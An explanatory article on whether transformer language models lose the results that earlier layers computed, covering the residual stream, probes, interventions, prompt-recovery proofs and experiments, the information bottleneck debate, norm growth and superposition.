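# Do transformers lose what their earlier layers computed before they produce an output?

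## What would it mean for an earlier layer's result to be lost?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a text as input and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this in a series of layers, often dozens. Earlier layers may compute partial results, such as the sum inside a longer calculation, or the country a city is in when the question asks for that country's capital. Whether a partial result is lost before the model produces its output depends on what "lost" means, and researchers have tested for several different things.

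### How a transformer computes the next token

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. It then keeps one running vector at each token position, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

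A layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from the same position and from every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight it gives to the value from the key's position, a third vector that carries the content. The weighted sum of the values is then multiplied by a matrix to give the attention output. The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these models, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features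 and retrieving facts.

Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each one adds its output to it. If h(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, then

h(l + 1) = h(l) + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l

where the MLP sublayer takes its input after the attention output has gone in. Applying this rule from the bottom of the stack to the top gives

h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all attention outputs and all MLP outputs

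where L is the number of layers and h(0) is the embedding. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, a tutorial series on transformers, finds the word "residual" misleading here. It usually means what remains after something has gone, whereas a transformer layer produces an adjustment to its input. He prefers the picture of an assembly line, on which each module makes its own small change to a vector as it travels past.

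Normalization slightly complicates the sum. In the usual design, each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, and the model rescales once more before it computes the output, which keeps the numbers within a workable range. Barez and colleagues explain that, for any one input, this is close to multiplying by a single factor and then applying a fixed linear adjustment. The last hidden state is therefore still a sum of contributions, but how much each contribution counts depends on the size of the whole sum.

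At the last position, the model multiplies the final, normalized hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software around the model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

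Many papers use "feedforward" as another name for the MLP sublayer. The word also describes the whole pass, in which information goes from the first layer to the last and never loops back. Here it has only the second meaning.

### Why intermediate work might seem to disappear

The worry that earlier results are lost comes from the absence of loops. Layer 30 receives the hidden states that layer 29 outputs and has no access to the state at layer 12. Its attention sublayer can't retrieve that state either, because at other positions, too, it reads only the layer-30 inputs. Layer 12's result can therefore affect later layers only if the residual stream carries it to them. At the end, the model turns only one hidden state into scores for the next token, so one could reasonably conclude that most of the intermediate work is gone by then.

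Part of the answer is that each transformer layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, so an earlier layer's result stays there by default. If layers replaced the state, a result would survive only if every later layer reproduced it. Elhage and colleagues write that information a layer has added "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it". A subspace here is a set of directions in the vector space, and with thousands of dimensions there is room for different layers to write in different directions.

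The last hidden state is a sum that includes layer 12's output, but this does not guarantee that anyone, or any later layer, can pick that output out. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 14 cannot tell whether they were 9 and 5 or 8 and 6, and the hidden state has far more terms. A layer can also cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

### One example and four senses of "lost"

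Take the prompt "(4 + 5) × 3 =". The answer is 27, and the natural route to it goes through the intermediate result 9. (Some models split 27 into two tokens; it is simpler here to treat it as one.)

A model does not have to take that route. It could compute 12 + 15 or have memorized the answer, and then there would be no 9 to lose. There is some evidence that models do form intermediate results like this. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, expressions with three one-digit numbers and two operations. They applied the model's unembedding to hidden states partway through the model. In 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly (63.6 percent), the intermediate result was the top-ranked token at some layer between 16 and 27. *Verbalizable Representations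 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports a longer calculation. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top rank in a related decoder's output at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

Suppose, then, that some middle layer writes a 9 into the residual stream. There are four things one could mean by saying that the 9 is lost:

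- It is unrecoverable. No method, however powerful, could work out the 9 from the last hidden state. A mathematical proof bears on this, or an attempt to run the computation backwards.
- It is undecodable. The last hidden state does determine the 9, but no simple decoder can read it. The test is to train such a decoder and measure how often it is right.
- It is unused. A decoder can read the 9, but from some layer onwards changing it no longer changes anything. The test is an intervention: alter the value inside the model and watch the output.
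- It is unexpressed. The 9 does not occur in the text that the model produces, which one can check by reading the text.

### Recoverable in principle

Mutual information makes recoverability precise. It measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. Suppose someone fills the pattern (a + b) × c with random digits from 1 to 9. Before looking inside the model, an observer has about 3.9 bits of uncertainty about the sum a + b. The mutual information between the sum and the last hidden state is the full 3.9 bits if the hidden state determines the sum, and zero if the two are independent. The sum is less than fully recoverable only if at least two prompts with different sums end in exactly the same hidden state.

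*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such collisions practically never happen in standard models, so the whole prompt is recoverable in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that recovery has a single correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

A proof that everything can be recovered from the last hidden state does not show that the model's own intermediate results have survived. The 9 follows from the prompt, so anyone who can recover the 4 and the 5 from that state can add them, even if the model never computed a 9. Showing that the model's own result survived requires testing for the 9 itself.

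### Readable by a simple decoder

The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. To probe for the 9, a researcher would run the model on many prompts of the form (a + b) × c, save the hidden state at one layer and position for each, label it with the correct sum, and train the classifier on most of the pairs. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining prompts measures how readable the sum is at that layer and position. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that this can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the hidden state and the property. The estimate depends on the probe, though, and a weak probe can miss information that is there.

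A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer out of the hidden state. Belinkov describes one control for this, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels that it can only memorize. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, tend to pass this check more easily than nonlinear ones, which is one reason researchers favor them.

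Whether a result can be decoded can depend on the type of probe, so calling it "undecodable" means little without naming the probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at reading the results of arithmetic steps, while three other types of probe, one of them a small neural network, reached 80 to 90 percent accuracy in the best layers.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a more striking gap between what a hidden state contains and what a standard probe can read from it. He looked for a digit that appears in the question itself, which is simpler than a computed sum. He made groups of ten word problems that were identical except for that digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the end of the prompt had to come from it. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, a probe that could compare the ten versions identified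 the digit with an average accuracy of 0.85. A standard probe, which is given one prompt at a time, managed between 0.13 and 0.27, where guessing gives 0.10. Far more training data raised the best single-prompt result to 0.52. The digit had influenced the hidden state at the last position, yet someone relying on the standard probe would have reported it missing. The gap is specific to varied questions. On bare additions that differ only in their numbers, the standard probe read both operands almost perfectly, and "(4 + 5) × 3 =" is much closer to those additions than to the word problems.

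A linear probe can also read out a result that the model hasn't computed. A sum is a linear function of its parts, so a probe can output 9 from a hidden state that contains only a 4 and a 5. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report that linear probes could read intermediate results well right after the first layer of Llama 3.2-3B. At least where the intermediate result is a sum, copies of the operands would account for much of that score, so it is weak evidence that the model had already done the addition. Shalev Merin guards against this by scoring a probe only on how much it improves on a second probe that is given only the input digits.

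### Used by later layers

A probe is a separate classifier, and its success does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. Finding out what the model uses requires changing something inside it.

In the running example, a researcher could run the model on "(4 + 2) × 3 =", take the part of the hidden state that represents the sum, 6, and substitute it for the 9 in the original run. If the output changes from 27 to 18, later layers use the sum. Swapping only the sum is hard because the two prompts also differ in an operand. In two-step arithmetic problems, Shalev Merin found that swapping an intermediate value changed the final answer in 28 to 35 percent of pairs. After he excluded the directions that carried the copied input digit, the figure fell to between 1 and 3 percent, so most of the apparent effect had come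 from the copied digit.

Interventions show that models use some intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in the middle of the computation, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts that needed one unspoken step, the swap made the substituted concept's answer the top-ranked one in 70 percent of trials. The failures are harder to interpret because the model may not have used the concept, or the direction may have captured only part of how the model represents it.

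In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found the opposite outcome, a value that is easy to read but unused. They trained small transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with a third input, D, specifying which digit. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by B. Linear probes at D's position predicted the rounded quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers then replaced the keys and values that the output positions take from D's position with those from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N, or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84 percent of cases. The outputs were using D from that position, but not the quotient. The experiment tested only one route through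 a small model, and probes could read much of the same quantity before training, so the result is more a warning about probes than a finding about how large models do arithmetic.

Whether a model uses a result also depends on the token position. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. At the last token of the prompt, from layer 12 on, a probe read the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, but intervening there had no effect on the answer. Intervening at an earlier token did change it. The model had already extracted the information needed for the answer and did not use the copy at the last token.

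A result can also affect the output without remaining in the last hidden state. Suppose that layer 20 uses the 9 to produce 27, and layer 25 then removes the 9 from the residual stream. A probe on the last hidden state might not detect the 9, but the answer would still depend entirely on it. Intervening on the 9 before layer 20 would show that dependence.

### Expressed in the output

The 9 in the running example is unexpressed when the model answers 27 without first writing "4 + 5 = 9". This is the easiest of the four kinds of loss to establish, but it implies the least about the others. For example, Claude's answer depended on "spider" even though Claude never wrote the word.

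The output retains some information about the sum. With digits from 1 to 9, the answer 27 can come only from 9 × 3 or 3 × 9, so a reader who saw only the 27 would know that the sum was 9 or 3. The odds would favor 9 by four to one, because more pairs of digits add up to 9. The rest of the information is not in the text, but it may still be available to the model, which can use the keys and values stored at earlier positions (the KV cache) when it computes later tokens.

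## Can the input still be recovered from the last hidden state?

In exact arithmetic, the input can be recovered from the last hidden state, because different prompts almost never produce the same one. Actually recovering it is much harder. In one attempt with prompts of 512 tokens, a decoder trained for the task got about 5 percent of the tokens right, hardly more than it did with a network with random weights.

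### What layers can do to information

The data processing inequality sets the basic limit. If Z depends only on X, and perhaps on unrelated noise, then Z cannot have more mutual information with any third quantity Y than X has:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can combine or discard what is in X, but it cannot add information about Y that X lacked. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied this to neural networks. Each layer gets its input only from the layer before, so no later layer can recover information that an earlier one has lost.

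In a transformer, a layer's hidden states at all token positions, taken together, can't have more information about the input than the previous layer's, because they are computed only from those states. The hidden state at a single position can gain information from other positions. In "(4 + 5) × 3 =", the hidden state at the equals sign starts as the embedding of "=", which is the same whatever the digits are and so has no information about the sum. Attention then brings in information from the digits' positions, and the state at the equals sign can go from zero to the full 3.9 bits. The states as a whole gain nothing, because the digits' positions had that information from the start.

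The inequality doesn't require any loss either. It holds both for a layer that sets every state to zero and for one that keeps all the information. Since a language model adds no noise, its last hidden state keeps all the information about the prompt unless different prompts produce the same state.

### The information bottleneck dispute

An influential theory held that deep networks ought to discard most of their input. Tishby and Zaslavsky had classification in mind, where an input such as an image has far more entropy than its label. They built on an older method, the information bottleneck, which looks for a representation T of the input X that minimizes

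I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where Y is the label and β sets how much a bit of information about the label is worth. The ideal representation keeps what helps to predict Y and drops the rest. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that hidden layers "must compress the input" if the network is to do well on examples outside its training data.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported experiments that seemed to confirm this. As they trained small networks, the estimated mutual information between the layers and the input rose and then fell. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code, on a network that sorted 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. They found the same fall when the network's units used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, but not when they used ReLU, which sets negative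 numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The explanation lay in how the experimenters estimated the mutual information. They sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, tanh units produce values closer to −1 or 1. Most of these values fall in the two outermost bins, so a unit's binned value then carries only about one bit. The network itself doesn't bin its activity, and Saxe and colleagues point out that with continuous inputs and no noise, the true mutual information is generally infinite. With 4,096 discrete patterns, it would stay at 12 bits as long as each pattern produced a different vector of activities, however close together the vectors were.

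*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) came to a similar conclusion, calling the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer "provably vacuous" in networks without noise. The binned estimates had tracked clustering, in which the representations of same-class inputs move closer together. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) still found compression in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, using improved estimators and networks without saturating units, though the amount varied a lot between random initializations. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization.

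Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model, through its training and found that its representations first expanded and then slowly approached the bottleneck's theoretical optimum. Like an earlier method that Voita and colleagues used on transformers, theirs coarsens the hidden states. It rescales each state to unit length and then assigns it softly to a set of random reference directions. Most of their results also measure information about individual tokens, because full contexts rarely repeat. A fall in this measure means that hidden states for different tokens have become harder to tell apart at that resolution, not that any two prompts now produce the same hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that convergence to an optimal bottleneck isn't guaranteed, and cites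 work that found rich information in late layers.

### Why prompts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, with probability one, any two different prompts have different last hidden states at the final position. Their theorem covers transformers that predict each token from the ones before it, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the parameters start at random values and that training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

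Some components of a transformer do merge different inputs, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. Normalization, for instance, gives almost the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. The theorem is about prompts, though, and there are only finitely many of those, so they produce isolated points in the continuous space of vectors that a component has to handle.

The proof first shows that the last hidden state is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and common activation functions such as GELU have this property. So does the reciprocal square root in the normalization step, provided that a small added constant keeps its argument above zero. Adding, multiplying, dividing or chaining such functions gives another real-analytic function, and a transformer is a finite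 chain of them.

Now take two different prompts, s and s′, and consider the squared distance between their last hidden states,

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the parameters and r for the last hidden state. D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which the two states differ. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can switch off the layers, so that the state is just the last token's embedding plus its position. If they first differ at an earlier token, one can set an attention head so that the final position attends almost entirely to that token. The parameter settings at which the two prompts collide therefore have no volume. A random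 initialization has no chance of hitting them, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point has no chance of landing exactly on the curve.

Training might still move the parameters to values where two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by treating a gradient descent step as a map from the old parameters to the new ones. This map is also real-analytic, and it is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can't flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into one that has none. After every step, the parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution and avoid collisions with probability one, whatever training batches are chosen. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs and a finite union of sets without volume also has no volume.

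The proof doesn't rule out all collisions, since anyone can create one by giving two tokens identical embeddings. It also doesn't cover rounding or non-smooth activation functions. It guarantees only that the distance between two states is greater than zero, so the distance can be extremely small.

### Collision tests and SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and program code, and compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted a distance below 10^-6 as a collision, and found none in any of the six models they tested. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart. In its last layer the minimum was 0.620 according to one of the paper's tables and 1.274 according to another, but either figure is far above the threshold. (That the distance grows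 with depth is less impressive than it looks, because hidden states themselves tend to get larger.)

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. For Gemma3-1B, this came to more than 343 billion pairs. They again found no collisions. This is good evidence about ordinary text and close variants of it, although the test covered only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs.

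The same paper presents SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It starts at the first position, tries tokens until one produces the observed state, and then uses that token when searching for the second. Because each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, exactly one token always matches. The search takes at most the number of positions times the vocabulary size in trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

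SIPIT shows that stored hidden states are as privacy-sensitive as the text itself, but it shows much less about what the last position's state retains. At each step it only has to identify the token at the current position, and the hidden state there started from that token's embedding. The algorithm would therefore succeed even if very little information moved between positions. Nikolaou and colleagues write that exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. With a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials if the states at every position are available. Someone who had only the last state and tried every possible prompt would have about 10^94 to test.

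### From the prompt to the intermediate result

If the last hidden state determines the prompt "(4 + 5) × 3 =", it also determines the intermediate result 9. It even determines the exact hidden state at layer 12, because one could recover the prompt, run the model on it again, and stop at layer 12. In this sense, a transformer in exact arithmetic never loses its intermediate results.

This is a weak sense, however, since it doesn't require the model to have computed the 9. The theorem also applies at initialization, so the last hidden state of a transformer with random weights determines the 9 too, even though that model can't do arithmetic. When a probe fails, recoverability rules out only one explanation, that the information was no longer there.

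### Rounding and near-collisions

Real models round their numbers. Many run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits, so 1 and 1.003 are stored as the same number. Two hidden states that would differ in exact arithmetic can therefore be identical in memory.

If prompts can be long enough, some must share a last hidden state, because there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states. A hidden state of 4,096 entries at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds that at a length of about 3,900 tokens, and many models accept far longer prompts. Most of these prompts are random strings of tokens, though, and ordinary text is much more predictable, so the count doesn't imply that two documents a person might write will ever share one.

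In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) found a type of prompt for which the input becomes hard to recover much sooner. They compare two sequences that are identical except that the second repeats its last token once more. They prove that the last hidden states of the two get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, provided that the influence of positional information fades with distance. This happens because attention outputs weighted averages, and one more copy of a token changes the average less when the sequence is longer.

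They then asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a sequence and compared its final states for sequences that differed by a single 1. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. When the digits before the end varied, the states stayed apart at longer lengths, but the difference still shrank as the sequences grew. In a related copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

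This means that for some short, sensible prompts, the last hidden state can come close to losing part of the input in the strictest sense. The states at all positions together would still show the count, because there is one for every token. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee a minimum distance, and with the collision tests, since long runs of a single token are rare in web text and code.

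Barbero and colleagues also observed failures in a larger model, Gemini 1.5. They showed it a row of 1s with a single 0 at the end and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first. Their explanation is that information from an early token can reach the final position along many paths, through attention at each of the later tokens, while the last token has only one path. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 improved the answers considerably. This suggests that part of the problem was how much attention the model gave to the 0, rather than a hard limit on what its hidden states could hold.

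Rounding the model's weights was less of a problem. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances in the last layer were larger than at full precision. SIPIT still recovered every token of 50 short prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither result shows what happens when the hidden states themselves are stored at low precision.

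### What a trained decoder recovers

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), Badger tried to recover prompts from the last state alone. He trained a small transformer to predict the next token, froze it, and kept only its last-layer state at the final position. He then used a second network, usually of the same size and design, to try to reconstruct the entire input from this one vector. He trained this decoder on 512-token pieces of web text and tested it on text it hadn't seen.

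The decoder got 5.01 percent of the tokens right when the first network was trained and 4.67 percent when it was untrained. Badger repeated the experiment with masked mixers, which combine positions using weights that don't depend on the text. The decoder also scored 4.67 percent with an untrained mixer, which suggests that a decoder can score about that much just by guessing common tokens. If so, training a transformer to predict text added almost nothing that this decoder could use.

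To check whether the decoder was too weak or 512 tokens were too many for one vector, Badger trained networks of the same design as autoencoders, with the sole aim of making their input reconstructible. A new decoder recovered 33.5 percent of the tokens from the frozen transformer autoencoder and 77 percent from the mixer. The decoders trained together with the autoencoders recovered 43.3 and 91.8 percent, which rose to 95.4 and 99.6 percent with inputs of 256 tokens. A vector of this size can therefore hold a few hundred tokens in a form that a decoder can read, but next-token training doesn't produce that form.

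Larger models did only slightly better. The table gives the share of tokens that Badger's decoders recovered from two pretrained models.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The decoder therefore got five or six of 16 tokens right. More uniform text was easier to recover. With BERT large, an older model that reads text in both directions, accuracy at 16 tokens was 40 percent on general web text and 72 percent on mathematical pages. Badger thinks the length and variety of the text also explain why earlier researchers could recover short conversational prompts, in some cases from output probabilities alone.

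He thinks recovery is poor because a language model doesn't need to pack its whole input into one vector. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, and the model can attend to those at their own positions. An autoencoder's decoder receives only the vector, so the vector has to contain the whole input.

The autoencoders don't fully answer the objection about weak decoders, because they show only that the decoder can read a vector made to be readable. A language model's state might contain the same information in a form that would take a much better decoder, or far more training, to recover. Badger limited his search to what could be found with about 96 hours of computing on a V100, an older data-center GPU, and he defines invertibility by what is feasible. He agrees that, for any finite set of inputs, practically all language models assign each input its own state.

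### Usable information

Nikolaou and colleagues and Badger were measuring different things, and a definition by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, makes the difference exact. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of prediction methods that the observer may use, such as all linear probes, or all neural networks of a certain size. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, where the surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gave it. Let H_V(Y) be the same when the method has to predict Y without seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, that X has about Y is the difference:

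I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. For a certain set of linear predictors, it is the R² of linear regression, apart from a scaling factor.

Encryption illustrates the difference between usable information and mutual information. An encrypted message determines the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could work out the key. The two therefore have the same mutual information with anything one might want to know. But for an observer who can only read ordinary language, the message has almost no usable information until it is decrypted. Computation can thus increase usable information, although the data processing inequality means it can't increase mutual information.

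The last hidden state of a language model is similar to an encrypted message. It has complete information about the prompt if V contains every method, as the theorem guarantees for exact arithmetic, but little usable information about most tokens of a long prompt if V contains only the decoders that Badger could train. The clearest case is his untrained transformer. The theorem applies to it, so its last hidden state almost certainly determined all 512 tokens, yet the decoder did no better than it might have by guessing.

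Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe or an inversion method fails. Apart from rounding, that is correct. But the model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract. They have fixed weights and only a few steps of computation left, so they can't search through 10^94 prompts to recover what an earlier layer computed. Whether they can use a result depends on the form it is in.

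Layers can make information easier or harder for a linear probe to read without changing the mutual information. Before a model has worked out "(4 + 5) × 3", its hidden states may contain the three digits but not the 27. A linear probe can't get the product from separate copies of the digits, because multiplication isn't linear. Once some layer has written 27 into the residual stream, a linear probe can read it. A later layer could then make the 27 unreadable again by writing over it.

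## What happens to a result after a layer writes it into the residual stream?

A result that a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers have found attention heads that remove almost all of an earlier head's output, and in several current models each layer, on average, partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. Even a result that isn't cancelled can get harder to use as later layers add to the stream, because it becomes a smaller part of the total and other results overlap with it.

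### The final state as a sum

The last hidden state is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. If layer 5 adds a vector r, r is still a term in the sum at every later layer. The embedding also stays in the sum, and Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path from it to the unembedding that bypasses every layer. This path helps predict common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

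A later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix W. Apart from the rescaling by normalization, this gives

W h = W r + W (everything else)

so the layer receives r's part as though the two layers were directly connected. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights "virtual weights". These describe how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

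A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added to the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved".

### Dilution

The norm of the residual stream vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) usually grows as the stream passes through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Many other models also have long stretches of exponential growth, although in a few the norm falls at some depths. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known in transformers that normalize the input to each sublayer, which is the usual design.

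Some growth follows from addition alone. If a layer adds c to the state h, then

‖h + c‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·c + ‖c‖²

where h·c is positive if the two vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. The norm therefore grows unless c points against h strongly enough. If all contributions had the same length and were at right angles to one another, 100 of them would add up to a vector only ten times as long as one. Exponential growth is much faster, and it requires later layers to write larger vectors. They do this in GPT-2 XL, where the attention weights also get larger with depth at about the same rate.

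Suppose that layer 9 of a 48-layer model (with the first layer numbered 0) writes a result, and that the stream grows by 4.5 percent at each of the 38 layers that follow. The stream ends up 1.045^38 ≈ 5.3 times as long. If no layer changes the result itself, its share of the stream's length falls to about a fifth of what it was. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that layers receive normalized inputs, so what they compute depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its scale. Normalization scales the longer stream back down to the same length, which makes the old result smaller in the next layer's input.

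A smaller share isn't necessarily less readable. Suppose a model writes +2u for "yes" and −2u for "no", where u is a direction of length 1, and all other contributions are at right angles to u. When the stream has a norm of 20, a reader of the normalized state gets +0.1 or −0.1. When the norm has grown to 106, it gets about +0.019 or −0.019. A classifier that looks only at the sign is right every time in both cases. Each layer also has its own weights, so a late layer can learn larger ones to make up for the smaller input. (Rounding sets a limit to this, but a fivefold reduction normally stays well clear of it.)

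Dilution also affects the later layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes how a residual stream with a larger norm is harder to change, so a late layer has to write a larger vector to have the same effect. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of models designed to avoid the growth. *LayerRoPE* lists other remedies, including shrinking the normalized input to each sublayer more at greater depth and normalizing each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. These limit the growth and so slow the dilution of early results.

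### Interference

The "yes" and "no" example assumed that everything else was at right angles to u. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and models probably represent many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have been able to write to the stream and another 100 have yet to read from it. But they also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for communication between layers.

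A model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is known as superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that anything reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

For example, five features can share a plane if their directions are spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along the two neighboring directions gives 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. A neuron that responds only to readings above 0.5 therefore identifies the feature correctly. But if the features on either side of a third are active together, the reading is 0.62 for the third, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the active ones. The arrangement works as long as features are rarely active at the same time, and superposition appears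 in small trained networks under that condition. When features are often active together, the network gives the most important ones directions at right angles and drops the rest.

More dimensions make the overlaps much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 other features, each as strong as the result, are active in random directions, their overlaps partly cancel, and together they disturb the reading by about 16% of the result's strength. With 1,000 such features, the disturbance is about 50%.

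The same arithmetic shows when dilution does make a result harder to read. Suppose a result accounts for 10 percent of the stream's length and the rest of the stream points in a random direction. Along its own direction, the result is 6.4 times as strong as the interference from the rest of the stream. After the fivefold dilution, it is only 1.2 times as strong, and a reader would often get it wrong. These figures are rough because real contributions aren't random. Training can also give a reader a direction that avoids the most heavily used parts of the space, which makes the result easier to read.

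Interference is also a problem for researchers. Two features can appear connected only because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, see these apparent connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single example to explaining how a model works in general.

### A result that is gone but has been used

To remove a result completely, a later component has to write its negative. In this simplified case, u stands for the intermediate result 9 in "(4 + 5) × 3 =", and v for the answer, 27:

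- Layer 5 computes the sum and writes +2u.
- Layer 12 reads the u and writes v. The stream now contains 2u + v.
- Layer 20 reads the u and writes −2u. The stream now contains v.

Suppose layer 5 writes its output to the residual stream along a direction u, and layer 12 uses that output to compute and write another vector, v. Even if the last hidden state has no component along u, layer 5's output still affected the computation, because layer 12 wouldn't have written v without it.

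To remove the result exactly, layer 20 also has to write the right amount. If it writes −1.8u, a tenth of the result remains. Exact removal is difficult unless the stream's norm is predictable, because layer 20 reads a normalized copy of the stream, in which 2u appears larger or smaller depending on everything else in it. This may be one reason that streams grow, since a model can also make old results matter less by writing new ones on a larger scale.

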